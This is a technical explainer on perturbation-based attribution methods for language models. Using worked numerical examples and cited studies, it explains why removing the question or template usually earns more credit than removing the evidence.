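# Structural dominance in perturbation-based attribution: why removing the question or template outweighs removing the evidence

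## How does removing part of a prompt produce an importance score?

Perturbation-based attribution methods estimate how much each part of an input contributed to a model's output. They remove a part, run the model again and measure how much the output changes. For a large language model, this gives a score for each word, sentence or passage of the prompt. People use these scores to check whether an answer relies on the documents in the prompt, to shorten long prompts and to find planted instructions. The scores are easy to misread because the question itself often gets the highest one, a pattern described here as "structural dominance".

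A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To generate text, the software picks one, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of token probabilities, each conditional on the prompt and on the response tokens before it. Long products of numbers below one become tiny, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum:

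$$\log p(y \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{L} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $L$ is the number of tokens in the response and $y_{<t}$ is the tokens before position $t$. The log-probability is zero for a response the model was certain to give, and it falls without limit as the response becomes less likely. With natural logarithms, a tenfold drop in probability lowers the log-probability by about 2.3, whatever the starting probability.

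An example prompt has three parts. The passage reads "In 1997, NASA's Cassini space probe was launched to explore Saturn", the question is "When was the Cassini launched?", and the last line sets the format of the reply and ends in "Answer:". The model responds "Cassini was launched in 1997." The passage is an evidence unit because it contains a fact that could supply the content of the answer. The question and the format line are structural units, which set the task and the form of the reply.

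### Five steps

Getting from this prompt to a set of scores takes five steps:

1. Divide the prompt into units, each of which will get one score.
2. Choose which units are eligible for credit.
3. Remove one or more eligible units.
4. Score the output under the changed prompt.
5. Turn the changes in the score into credit for each unit.

Each step involves a choice that can change the ranking. In *Explaining by Removing*, Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) analysed 26 explanation methods and found that three decisions define each one: how it removes features, which model behaviour it examines and how it summarises each feature's influence. They combined these choices in new ways to create more than 60 new methods. The three decisions correspond to steps 3 to 5. Prompts also require steps 1 and 2 because text is not already divided into features.

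The Cassini prompt could be split into three units, or the passage alone could be split into eleven words. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses sentences as units. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) scores sentences first, then splits a few of them into phrases or words and scores again.

Eligible units are the parts of the prompt that may receive attribution, and the rest of the prompt stays in place in every run. ContextCite, for instance, scores only the context and keeps the query unchanged.

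The simplest way to remove part of a prompt is to delete it, which shortens the prompt and shifts the text that follows. The alternative is to overwrite it with other tokens. *TextGenSHAP* (Enouen, Nakhost and colleagues, 2023) replaces each removed token with a padding token, while *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's end-of-sequence token.

### Scoring the output

Most of the methods here use fixed-response scoring, also known as teacher forcing. The researcher keeps the original response and uses the formula above to compute its log-probability under the changed prompt, without generating a new response. At each position, the model receives the changed prompt and the original response tokens up to that point, even if it would have written different ones. For example, with the passage removed, the probability of "1997" is still computed after "Cassini was launched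 in". Because all the response tokens are known in advance, one forward pass scores the whole response.

The same method can explain part of a response. To explain the date alone, one computes the log-probability of "1997" given the prompt and the words before it, and ignores the rest of the sum. Monteiro Paes and colleagues divide the sum by the number of response tokens, which doesn't change the ranking of units because the response is the same in every run.

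The other approach is to let the model write a new answer and compare it with the original. This is the only option when a model's provider returns text without probabilities. Monteiro Paes and colleagues try several measures for the comparison, including the similarity of the two texts' embeddings and a second model's estimate of whether one text implies the other. They found that some of these gave attributions close to those from the log-probabilities. Enouen and colleagues also regenerate the answer for each masked prompt, and store the answers in a tree as they go to avoid decoding the same one twice.

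The two approaches can disagree about the same removal. Suppose that after a unit is removed, the model's most likely response becomes "It was launched in 1997." Fixed-response scoring records a loss because the original wording is now less likely, even though the date is the same. A comparison by meaning would show almost no change. Conversely, a removal may halve the probability of the original answer but leave it the most likely one. If the software always picks the most likely token, the regenerated text is identical, so comparing the two texts shows no change.

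### Leave-one-out

The simplest rule for assigning credit gives each unit its removal effect, meaning the fall in the output score when that unit goes and everything else stays. This is leave-one-out:

$$s_i = \log p(y \mid x) - \log p(y \mid x_{\setminus i})$$

where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the prompt without unit $i$. Suppose that the Cassini response has probability 0.5 under the full prompt and 0.05 without the passage. The passage then scores log 0.5 − log 0.05, or about 2.3. A negative score would mean that the response became more likely once the unit was gone.

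Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish contributive attribution, which finds the text that led a model to a statement, from corroborative attribution, which finds text that supports the statement. Scores from removing part of a prompt are contributive. If the model had drawn the wrong answer, "1979", from the passage, the passage could still get a high score even though it doesn't support that answer.

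Leave-one-out can underrate repeated information. If a second sentence in the passage repeated the year, removing either sentence would still leave the year in the prompt. Both would score close to zero, even though the model may depend heavily on the pair. Detecting that dependence requires removing several units at once.

### ContextCite

ContextCite scores sentences by removing them at random and fitting a regression. For a context of $d$ sentences, the algorithm draws a random list of $d$ ones and zeros, deletes the sentences marked zero and computes the probability of the original response from what is left. It repeats this for a chosen number of lists. It then converts each probability $p$ to $\log \frac{p}{1-p}$, because a linear model suits an unbounded quantity better than one limited to between 0 and 1. Finally, it fits a linear model that predicts the converted probability from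 the ones and zeros, and uses the weight on each sentence as its score.

The regression is a LASSO, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. This suits the data, since Cohen-Wang and colleagues found few relevant sentences even in long contexts, counting a sentence as relevant if deleting it changes the response's probability at least twofold. Sparsity also reduces the number of removals the method needs. In one of their examples, 32 random removals were enough to fit weights for 98 sentences, which ordinary regression could not do.

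On two question-answering sets and one news-summary set, ContextCite with 32 removals matched or beat leave-one-out and the other baselines. No method can beat leave-one-out at picking the single sentence whose removal hurts most, because leave-one-out measures that directly. Any advantage ContextCite has must therefore come from predicting the effect of removing several sentences at once.

ContextCite gives each sentence an even chance of deletion in each draw, so a typical run loses about half its context. Its scores therefore describe the model's behaviour across prompts with much more text missing than in leave-one-out, which stays close to the full prompt. Monteiro Paes and colleagues fit a similar linear model but remove only a few units at a time to stay close to the original.

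### The Shapley value

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides the winnings of a team among its members. Imagine adding the eligible units to the prompt one by one, in some order, and noting how much the output score rises when unit $i$ arrives. The Shapley value is the average of that rise over all possible orders:

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

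The sum runs over all $n!$ orders $\pi$ of the $n$ eligible units, $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of units that come before $i$ in that order, and $v(S)$ is the output score when only the eligible units in $S$ are present. *TokenShapley* (Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives an equivalent form that averages the effect of adding $i$ over all subsets of a given size, then averages over the sizes.

The passage with the repeated year shows how the Shapley value differs from leave-one-out. Suppose the question and format line stay fixed, and the log-probability of the response is −6 with neither sentence, −1 with either one alone and −0.7 with both. Leave-one-out gives each sentence 0.3. The Shapley value averages over the two orders in which the sentences can be added. A sentence raises the log-probability by 5 when added first and by 0.3 when added second, so each gets 2.65. The two values add up to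 5.3, the whole difference between having both sentences and having neither. Shapley values always add up to this difference, but leave-one-out scores generally do not. The rise when a unit is added last is its leave-one-out score, so the Shapley average includes that score.

Despite their different formulas, the Shapley value and ContextCite can both be computed by fitting a linear model to the scores of many partial inputs. KernelSHAP is a standard way of doing this for the Shapley value, and *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?* (2026), a study of models that read images as well as text, describes it. KernelSHAP gives most weight to inputs that are nearly empty or nearly complete, whereas ContextCite samples all subsets evenly.

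### The cost in model runs

Fixed-response scoring requires one forward run per changed prompt, so a method's compute depends on how many prompts it tries. For the 98-sentence context, that number varies very widely between methods.

| Method | Runs for $n$ units | Runs for 98 units |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | $n + 1$ | 99 |
| ContextCite | as many as the user chooses | 32 in the example above |
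| Shapley value, exact | $2^n$ | about $3 \times 10^{29}$ |
| Shapley value, 50 random orders | about $50n$ | about 4,900 |

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) puts the practical limit for exact Shapley values at about 20 features, which already means a million evaluations. Beyond that, one averages over a random sample of orders. The estimate is unbiased, and its variance shrinks in proportion to the number of orders. *Shapley Context Pruning* (2026) uses 50 orders for about ten passages and recommends more. Thousands of runs for a single input are not unusual, according to *Do VLMs Answer Without Looking?*

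Some methods reduce the amount of computation, but each has a limitation. Monteiro Paes and colleagues use a local version that considers only a unit's neighbours in the text, so the computation grows in proportion to the number of units. Xiao and colleagues compute exact values quickly by replacing the language model's score with a nearest-neighbour lookup, but the values are exact for the lookup rather than for the language model. Liang and colleagues mask all the eligible tokens together and divide the resulting change among them by working backwards through the network. This takes two forward passes and one backward pass, but requires access to the model's internals.

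Even leave-one-out can take far more computation than writing the answer did when it means running a large model 99 times over a long prompt. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) reduces that computation with several techniques. A model that reads from left to right repeats the same computation for all the text before the removed part, so storing and reusing it made the calculation about 1.6 times faster in practice. Another technique is to remove whole paragraphs first, then test single sentences only inside the paragraphs that mattered. A small model can also replace a large one of the same family. The scores from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model had a correlation of 0.94 with those from the 70-billion-parameter version. Combined, the techniques gave speedups of more than 300 times, and attributing a response then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to generate it.

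The paragraph trick assumes that removing a paragraph has about the same effect as removing its sentences one at a time and adding up the effects. Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.97 between the joint effect and this sum on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The repeated year would break the assumption, because its separate effects add up to 0.6 while the joint effect is 5.3.

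Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, give the current answer to how few runs leave-one-out needs in principle. They let each of the $n$ tokens vary continuously from 0 (present) to 1 (deleted), which makes the output score a smooth function, and expand that function as a Taylor series around the full prompt. Their key assumption, stability, is that the coefficients of the series shrink fast enough at higher degrees. If it holds, $O(\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon)$ evaluations, a bound that does not depend on prompt length, suffice to estimate all $n$ leave-one-out values to an error proportional to $\varepsilon$, with high probability. They also prove that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

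An "evaluation" in that theorem takes more computation than a plain forward run, because it also returns gradients and higher derivatives. There is little evidence so far on whether large models are stable in the required sense. Liaw and colleagues tested a one-billion-parameter Llama model on a prompt with twelve chunks of text, one of which held the answer. They computed that chunk's value exactly and sketched the other eleven. The coefficients shrank over the four degrees they measured. They present the experiment as a proof of concept and acknowledge that with twelve chunks it may be quicker to compute every value directly.

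Gradient methods measure how steeply the response's log-probability changes when each token's internal representation shifts very slightly, without removing any tokens. Attention methods use the weights with which the model draws on earlier tokens, which are already computed during generation. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) warn that plain averages of these weights are unreliable, and instead learn from actual removals how far to trust each part of the attention mechanism.

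## Why does the question get most of the credit?

Leave-one-out and the Shapley value count every fall in the probability of the response, whatever caused it. That probability falls if the model loses access to the year, but it usually falls much more if the model no longer has any reason to talk about Cassini. Removing the question disrupts generation whatever the evidence is, so the attribution concentrates on the question. *Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (Sengupta, Pandey and colleagues, 2026) calls this "structural dominance".

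The question gets most of the credit for three reasons. First, evidence has little effect without a question or instruction. Second, the question and the format line can affect every word of the response, while the passage may affect only one detail, such as a year. Third, when evidence is removed, the model can often find the same information elsewhere in the prompt or draw on what it learned in training, but it can rarely recover a missing question this way.

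### Evidence does little until something is asked

Suppose the question is "Was Cassini launched before 2000?" and the response is "Yes". Without the question, nothing in the prompt calls for "Yes", even if the passage is included. The passage can settle the answer only when the question is present. The numbers below are invented, and the format line stays in the prompt throughout.

| Prompt contains | Probability of "Yes" | Log-probability |
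|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.0003 | −8.1 |
| passage only | 0.0003 | −8.1 |
| question only | 0.5 | −0.7 |
| both | 0.99 | −0.01 |

Leave-one-out gives the passage a score of about 0.7 and the question 8.1. The passage adds its 0.7 only when the question is present, so removing the question removes that 0.7 too, and leave-one-out counts it in both scores. The other 7.4 in the question's score comes from making "Yes" a sensible reply, which the question does with or without the passage.

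If the question had no effect on its own, the question and the evidence would get equal credit. The evidence's dependence on the question therefore guarantees the question at least as much credit as the evidence, but it can't explain why the question gets more than ten times as much.

### How much of the response each unit affects

A leave-one-out score, like the log-probability it is computed from, is a sum with one term for each response token. Suppose the original response is "Cassini was launched in 1997." Without the passage, the model can still copy "Cassini" and "launched" from the question, so it is mainly the year that becomes less likely. Without the question, the model might start by summarising the passage or naming Saturn instead, so nearly every word of the original response becomes less likely.

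The Shapley value adds up over tokens in the same way. *Shapley Context Pruning* gives the classical result that it is the only rule to satisfy efficiency, symmetry, dummy player and additivity. Additivity means that if a score is the sum of two other scores, each unit's value is the sum of its values for those two, so a unit's Shapley value for the whole response is the sum of its values for the tokens. None of the four conditions depends on why the score changed. Efficiency requires the values to add up to the total, symmetry requires interchangeable units to get equal credit, and the dummy player condition requires a unit that never changes the score to get zero.

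Counting words somewhat overstates how much of the response depends on the question. Under fixed-response scoring, the model also receives the earlier words of the original response. By the time it reaches "Cassini was launched", it can largely infer the question from those words, so most of the loss should fall on the first few words.

Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, found a related pattern in longer outputs. They removed parts of the input and earlier reasoning steps one at a time, and measured the average log-probability per token of each later step. The input's importance relative to earlier reasoning was highest for the first steps, then fell, and generally rose again between about half and four-fifths of the way through. They interpret the rise as the model checking its answer against the problem, but have not yet tested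 this. A long response therefore keeps adding to the question's score, though at an uneven rate.

Often only a minority of words depend on distant evidence. *Short-Context Dominance* (2025) compares the probability of an answer's correct next token given the full text with its probability given only the most recent part. Just over half of the answer tokens exceeded a cutoff of 0.05 to 0.07 for the shift between the two, which suggests that many of the others gained little from the earlier text.

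*Quantifying the Plausibility of Context Reliance in Neural Machine Translation* (2023) uses this kind of comparison to decide which parts of a translation to explain. Its method first finds the generated tokens that the preceding context influenced, then attributes only those tokens to particular words in the context. In its example, the influenced tokens are feminine forms in an Italian translation, and the context words they are attributed to include "she".

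### Evidence often has a backup

In long illustrated documents, a number from a chart often reappears in the text or in a summary. Yuan, Yao and colleagues (2026) examined questions about such documents in *One Fact, Many Places*. For 19.5% of the questions in their main sample, an exact copy of a required fact appeared outside the location that the benchmark marks as the source. Financial reports had the most copies.

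Yuan and colleagues studied how copies affect removal tests, using 59 facts with copies and 98 without. They gave four models six pages per question and covered the relevant lines. When a fact had a copy, 76–94% of the correct answers stayed correct with only the marked source covered, and 20–53% did with every known copy covered as well. So 41–56% of the correct answers became wrong only when the known copies were covered along with the marked source.

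There were only 25 to 32 such answers per model, in a sample chosen to contain copies. The effect is still too large to be explained by chance or by the loss of text in general. The lower end of every 95% interval was above 22 percentage points, and covering random lines of the same area changed at most about 10% of answers.

ContextCite split the credit among the copies, whereas leave-one-out could have lost it altogether. Yuan and colleagues ran ContextCite with 128 random removals per prompt on the one text-only model. With a copy present, the block of text containing the marked source had an average rank of 13.0, compared with 2.7 without one, and it received about a third as much credit. All the copies together received about as much credit as a single source without a copy.

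The backup can also be in the model's weights. If the model learned the launch date in training, it can give the year without the passage. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) tested this by controlling what the model knew. The researchers fine-tuned three models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, on a set of cybersecurity documents. They built 1,987 multiple-choice questions, each with a context mixing three segments from those documents with three from documents left out of the fine-tuning. Then they compared the scores from four attribution methods before and after fine-tuning.

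Three of the methods, including ContextCite and AttriBoT, use the log-probability of the response, and their scores fell after fine-tuning. TokenShapley uses the model's internal representations, and its scores changed only slightly. The rankings changed under all four methods. Agreement between the rankings before and after fine-tuning was 0.34–0.56 on a scale from 0 to 1 that gives most weight to the top places. Two unrelated rankings of six segments would average about 0.3 on that scale, so the lowest values are close to chance.

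Trinh and colleagues also tried to use the scores to tell which segments the model already knew. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A low score can therefore mean either that a segment is irrelevant or that the model already has the information. The study helps explain why evidence scores are low, but it can't show how much credit the question would have received, because the question stayed in place in every run.

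A simpler check for memory is to ask the question without the passage. *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2026) uses this check to filter out memorised facts, counting a fact as prior knowledge if the model still answers correctly.

A question seldom has this kind of protection. The model can't learn from training what a particular user wants to know, and most prompts state the question only once, though earlier turns in a chat may make it obvious. If each word is a separate unit, the remaining words of a question can also make up for a missing one. For example, "When was the Cassini?" is still fairly easy to interpret without "launched". The question's lead is therefore clearest when the whole question is one unit.

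### A worked example

Three units are enough to compare leave-one-out with the Shapley value. In the Cassini prompt, let Q be the question, P the passage and T the format line. The table gives invented log-probabilities, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), of "Cassini was launched in 1997." for every combination of these units.

| Units present | log p(y) |
|---|---|
| none | −30 |
| P | −24 |
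| Q | −12 |
| T | −28 |
| P and T | −15 |
| Q and P | −9 |
| Q and T | −4 |
| Q, P and T | −1 |

Leave-one-out compares the full prompt with the three prompts that lack one unit:

- Q: −1 − (−15) = 14
- T: −1 − (−9) = 8
- P: −1 − (−4) = 3

As shares of the total of 25, that is 56% for the question, 32% for the format line and 12% for the passage.

The Shapley value uses all six orders in which the three units can enter the prompt. In the order P, T, Q, for example, the passage raises the score from −30 to −24, the format line raises it to −15, and the question raises it to −1. In this order, the three units get 6, 9 and 14.

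| Order | Q | P | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q, P, T | 18 | 3 | 8 |
| Q, T, P | 18 | 3 | 8 |
| P, Q, T | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| P, T, Q | 14 | 6 | 9 |
| T, Q, P | 24 | 3 | 2 |
| T, P, Q | 14 | 13 | 2 |
| **Average** | **17.17** | **5.67** | **6.17** |

Each row adds up to 29, the difference between the full prompt and an empty one. The question gets 59% of it, the format line 21% and the passage 20%. Averaging over subsets has raised the passage's share, but also the question's.

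Changing the weights on the six orders would also leave the question ahead of the passage, because the question adds at least 14 in every order and the passage never adds more than 13. An ordinary linear fit to all eight log-probabilities gives 17.75 for the question, 6.75 for the format line and 6.25 for the passage. This fit is ContextCite's regression without its sparsity penalty or its conversion of probabilities.

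The passage's 13 comes from the ordering where it is added after the format line but before the question. Without a question to answer, the model is likely to restate the passage, which already contains "Cassini", "launched" and "1997". The passage therefore partly substitutes for the question, and some of its Shapley value has nothing to do with supplying the date. This overlap also hides the dependence seen in the "Yes" example, where the passage had no effect until the question was added.

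### Separating memory from the number of words

The prompt without the passage scores −4 in this example because the model has partly memorized the date. Suppose it had not, and the score without the passage fell to −7. The passage's leave-one-out score would rise from 3 to 6. The question's score would stay at 14, because both runs used to compute it include the passage, and the question would still get half of the total.

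The Shapley value also uses the other prompts without the passage. If forgetting the date lowers each of their scores by the same 3 nats, the passage's value rises by 3, to 8.67, and the other two values don't change, so the question's share falls from 59% to 54%.

Even when the model doesn't know the answer without the passage, the passage's score is limited. If the model assigns equal probability to $N$ answers, a passage that identifies the right one raises that answer's log-probability by $\log N$. For a year chosen from a thousand candidates, the increase is about 6.9 nats. To match the question's 14 nats, the passage would have to identify one answer among about 1.2 million.

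The number of words is a separate matter, and it shows up when the log-probability is split between the year and the rest of the sentence. Suppose the year accounts for 0.1 of the 1 nat lost under the full prompt, 0.5 of the 15 lost without the question, 0.2 of the 9 lost without the format line, and 3.1 of the 4 lost without the passage. If the model doesn't remember the date, that last figure becomes 6.1 of 7. The leave-one-out scores are then:

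| What is scored | Date remembered? | Q | T | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole response | yes | 14 | 8 | 3 |
| Whole response | no | 14 | 8 | 6 |
| Year only | yes | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Year only | no | 0.4 | 0.1 | 6 |

If the model didn't remember the date, the passage's score would double and the question's would stay the same. Scoring only the year, instead of the whole answer, lowers the question's score by 13.6 and doesn't change the passage's. In this example, then, the model's memory reduces the passage's score, but the question scores higher because of the other words in the answer.

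The question's score for the year is so small because the words before the year, "Cassini was launched in", already restate most of the question. If the response were just "1997", the model would have to get that information from the question itself, and the question's score for the year would be higher. Contrastive scores, which compare the answer with a named alternative, are another attempt to isolate the content.

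### Does scoring units jointly reduce structural credit?

Joint scoring can restore credit to redundant evidence, but the question usually still gets more. The worked example shows this if we add a second copy of the passage and assume that it changes nothing while the other copy is present.

| | Question | Format line | Both copies together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 14 (64%) | 8 (36%) | 0 |
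| Shapley value | 16.08 (55%) | 6.75 (23%) | 6.17 (21%) |

As in the earlier example with the repeated year, only the Shapley value credits the evidence. Each copy gets 3.08, and together they get slightly more than the single passage did. The question's score is higher than under leave-one-out, but its share falls from 64% to 55% because the total now includes credit for the evidence.

If the copies are known, they can also be removed together. Yuan and colleagues automated this by using a model to find other regions that state the same fact, then covering them all. Across three models, the share of correct answers that survived fell from 76–86% to 32–38%, which closed 78% of the gap between covering one source and covering every annotated copy. This improves the test of whether an answer depends on the evidence, but it doesn't change the effect of removing the question.

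Joint prompt attribution searches for influential groups and doesn't require knowing in advance which units overlap. *XPROMPT* (Chang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) looks for a fixed number of tokens that, when masked together, make the original response least likely. Its algorithm starts with the tokens with the largest gradients, then repeatedly swaps a masked token for an unmasked one and keeps the swap if the response becomes less likely.

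Their motivating example is "Write a story about the doctor and his patient". The model can infer "doctor" from "patient" and vice versa, so removing one word at a time gives both a low score, and "his" gets the highest. Another prompt contains both "publish" and "publishing". Masking either one barely changed the output, but masking both changed it substantially.

Chang and colleagues tested the joint search on two models with 7 billion parameters, using 100 to 120 prompts from each of three datasets and masking three tokens per prompt. The gain was largest for Llama 2 on news items, where masking the tokens from the joint search reduced the response's probability to 0.604 of its original value, compared with 0.910 for tokens chosen by one-at-a-time removal and 0.944 for random tokens. On the other two datasets, Llama 2's ratios were 0.549 and 0.710 with the joint search, compared with 0.602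 and 0.760 with one-at-a-time removal. For Vicuna, the other model, the gaps between the two methods were 0.03 to 0.07.

"Doctor" and "patient" are part of the instruction, so in that example the joint search gives more credit to structural text. The objective doesn't exclude question or template tokens, so a search for the greatest disruption is likely to select them. In the original three-unit example, the question is the most disruptive single unit to remove. The most disruptive pair is the question and the passage, with a fall of 27 nats, compared with 23 for the question and format line and 11 for the passage and format line.

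Other methods assign credit to combinations of units as well as to single units. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a film review that says an actor "never fails to impress". Single-word scores treat "never" and "fails" as separately positive, while an interaction score credits the double negative. SPEX can handle about 1,000 units because it assumes that only a few combinations matter, whereas earlier interaction methods were limited to around 20.

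Kang and colleagues found that, on large inputs, SPEX predicted the model's output under random masking up to 20% better than single-unit scores did. *ProxySPEX* (2025) reports a similar advantage with a tenth of the model runs. It relies on the finding that when a large combination matters, smaller combinations within it usually matter too. SPEX's question-answering tests scored sentences from the articles or words from the paragraphs, but not the question. The results therefore show that pieces of evidence interact, but not what would happen to the question's share of the credit if it were scored too.

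The worked example suggests an answer. Its 29 nats can be split into the effect of each unit alone and the extra effect of each combination:

| Unit or combination | Effect |
|---|---|
| Q alone | 18 |
| P alone | 6 |
| T alone | 2 |
| Q with P | −3 |
| Q with T | 6 |
| P with T | 7 |
| All three | −7 |

A rule for sharing interactions can only divide up the last four rows, so it can't change the question's own 18 nats, which are already 62% of the total.

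Removing units in pairs without giving each pair its own credit changes even less. Wei and colleagues added random removals of two units to the single removals, doubling the number of runs. On a set of school maths problems, their measure of faithfulness to the model rose by less than 1% for each of four models. They still fitted a single weight per unit, so the extra runs could make those weights more precise but could not measure a joint effect.

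Redundancy and structural control are also distinct in systems made of several language-model agents. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes agents that contribute little content but can bring down the system when attacked, and pairs of agents that supply equivalent inputs, so that removing either one underestimates the contribution of both. Crediting such a pair properly would not reduce the damage that an attack on a low-content agent can do.

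Sengupta and colleagues claim to have solved both problems with a score called RISE. It measures how much a unit reveals about the output beyond what the rest of the prompt already reveals. Let $C$ be the whole prompt, $C_{-i}$ the prompt apart from unit $i$, and $Y$ the output. The score starts from the average gain in log-probability that comes from knowing the unit:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(Y \mid C) - \log p(Y \mid C_{-i})\right]$$

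Each unit's share is its gain divided by the total gain over all units. In one example, the prompt consists of a system message, three pieces of context and a question. Removal gave the question 0.92 of the credit. RISE-Lite, a lightweight version of the score, gave the question about zero, the system message 0.27 and the three pieces of context 0.21, 0.39 and 0.12.

The formula doesn't explain that result. If $p(Y \mid C_{-i})$ is the model's output distribution with the unit deleted, the expression is a leave-one-out score averaged over outputs, and the question should keep its large share. Sengupta and colleagues' own test on 30 GPT-2 prompts fits this reading, since RISE and leave-one-out have identical results on both measures. They also prove that two exact duplicates both get zero, as under leave-one-out. This is hard to reconcile with their example of someone who gets the same directions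 from two people, where they want the first person to receive the credit.

Strictly, $p(Y \mid C_{-i})$ averages over all the units that could have filled the gap, which is different from deleting the unit. On this reading, a format line that is the same in every prompt gets exactly zero credit, because it never varies and so carries no information. The question still gets credit if the same passage could have come with "When was it launched?" or "Where was it going?". Its credit drops to zero only when it makes no further difference to the output once the rest of the prompt is known, as in a dataset where each passage always comes with the same question.

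## How much credit do questions and template words get in experiments?

The Cassini question's shares of 56% and 59% came from invented numbers, and very few studies have measured such shares on real prompts. Most attribution studies, including ContextCite, keep the question in place and remove only evidence. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which studies models that read both images and text, perturbs only the image in one test and both the image and the question in another. Neither test perturbs the chat-template tokens. Sengupta and colleagues' figure of 0.92 for the question comes from a single prompt. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) defines a leave-one-out score for every token of the prompt, so a label such as "Question" can score higher than the evidence.

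Most of the other evidence comes from experiments with different aims, which count changed answers, measure accuracy or read attention weights.

### Removing one component at a time

In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026) tested whether language models can predict their own behaviour. In one task, a model had to say which part of a prompt most affects its answer. To measure each part's effect, they had a second model split the prompt into three components, then removed each one in turn and counted how often the first model's answer changed.

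In one example, Kalinda adds 4 pieces per minute to a 360-piece puzzle and her mother adds half as many. The question is how many hours they will need, followed by an instruction to give a smaller number than the calculation suggests. Claude Opus 4.7 gave the correct answer, 1, in all five samples and did not follow the instruction.

| Component removed | Five new answers | Changed |
|---|---|---|
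| Puzzle size and working speeds | 2, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 1 of 5 |
| Requirement to convert the answer to hours | 60, 60, 60, 60, 30 | 5 of 5 |
| Instruction to give a smaller number | 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0 of 5 |

The quantities are the evidence here, and removing them changed only one answer. This was partly luck, because with nothing left to calculate, the model guessed a small number of hours, which usually matched the correct answer. If the correct answer had been seven hours, the same five guesses would all have counted as changes.

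The second removal seems to have taken out the unit of time but not the whole question, because the model still answered with a duration. Four of the five answers were 60, which is the same hour expressed in minutes. Removing the component with the largest effect therefore changed only the form of those four answers. The third component is also an instruction, but removing it had no effect, so structural units don't always score highly.

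This example is one prompt with five samples per version. Zeng and colleagues also report an average score of 0.812 out of 1 for this task, across six models with 100 examples each. The score measures how often a model correctly named the component with the largest effect, so it doesn't show how often that component was structural. In the puzzle example, Opus 4.7 wrongly chose the instruction to give a smaller number.

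### Dividing the credit for a choice

The most direct measurement comes from *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (Mohammadi, 2024), a working paper on simulated customers that has since been rewritten with newer models. Mohammadi asked four open-weight models to choose between two products. In the main example, Flight A costs $200 and takes five hours, while Flight B costs $350 and takes two. The prompt ends "Answer with a single letter, A or B."

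The output score is the log-odds of the two letters, $\log \frac{p(A)}{p(B)}$. Mohammadi divided the prompt into 49 pieces. Each price or travel time was one piece, and so was almost every remaining word and line break. Mohammadi replaced each missing word with an underscore and estimated each piece's Shapley value from 1,000 random orders, starting from a prompt of underscores.

Some pieces push the model towards A and others towards B, so their values would partly cancel in a plain sum. Mohammadi therefore added up their sizes without the signs. The share of the four prices and travel times, the set $\mathcal{A}$, is

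$$q = \frac{\sum_{i \in \mathcal{A}} |\phi_i|}{\sum_{i} |\phi_i|}$$

For Muse Glimmer, a model from Meta, this share was 11.2%. The most influential piece was the letter "B" in the answer instruction, probably because without it the instruction names only A as a possible answer. Across 16 versions of the flight question with different prices and times, Muse Glimmer's median share was 8.6%. Google's Gemma 4 31B had the highest median, 37.7%, so the values a customer is supposed to compare got a minority of the credit in every model.

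These percentages depend on the number of pieces. If all 49 pieces got equal credit, the four values would get 8.2% in total. When the values get 11.2%, each price or travel time averages 2.8% and each other piece about 2.0%. When they get 37.7%, the averages are 9.4% and 1.4%. A single value therefore gets more credit than a typical other piece, especially for Gemma, but the other 45 pieces together still get most of the credit because there are so many of them.

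Mohammadi tested this dependence on a third model, Qwen 3.8 27B. The model's median share was 19.1% when every word was scored separately, and it stayed between 16.4% and 24.6% with other replacements for missing words and other output scales. Grouping words into larger units raised this share. When all the words except the four values formed a single unit, that unit still received more than a third of the credit.

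Not all the remaining credit is structural in the sense used here, either. The 45 other pieces include "Chicago" and "Atlanta", as well as words such as "costs" that indicate what a number means. The share left after subtracting the credit for the four values is therefore an upper limit on the structural share.

The mechanism also differs from the one in the Cassini example. If removing a word makes A and B less likely by the same factor, the log-odds don't change, so a general failure to answer would not by itself give the word any credit. The words around the prices and times received credit because removing them changed the relative probability of A and B.

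In this experiment, leave-one-out gives the evidence more weight than the Shapley value does. Removing one price or travel time from the complete prompt moved the answer several times as far as its Shapley value. The Shapley value also averages over prompts that are mostly underscores, where a lone "$200" means little. In the Cassini example, the Shapley value gave the passage a larger share than leave-one-out did, so leave-one-out does not always give the evidence more weight.

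A unit can also receive little credit but have a large effect on the answer. Mohammadi put a sentence before the question saying only that the respondent was a consumer. The sentence received about 1% of the credit, but it lowered the probability that Gemma 4 12B would choose the cheaper flight from 0.915 to about one half. Adding five blank lines after the question lowered that probability from 0.915 to 0.593. Four invisible characters raised Muse Glimmer's probability from 0.438 to 0.531, which made the cheaper flight its more likely choice.

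### Template words in few-shot prompts

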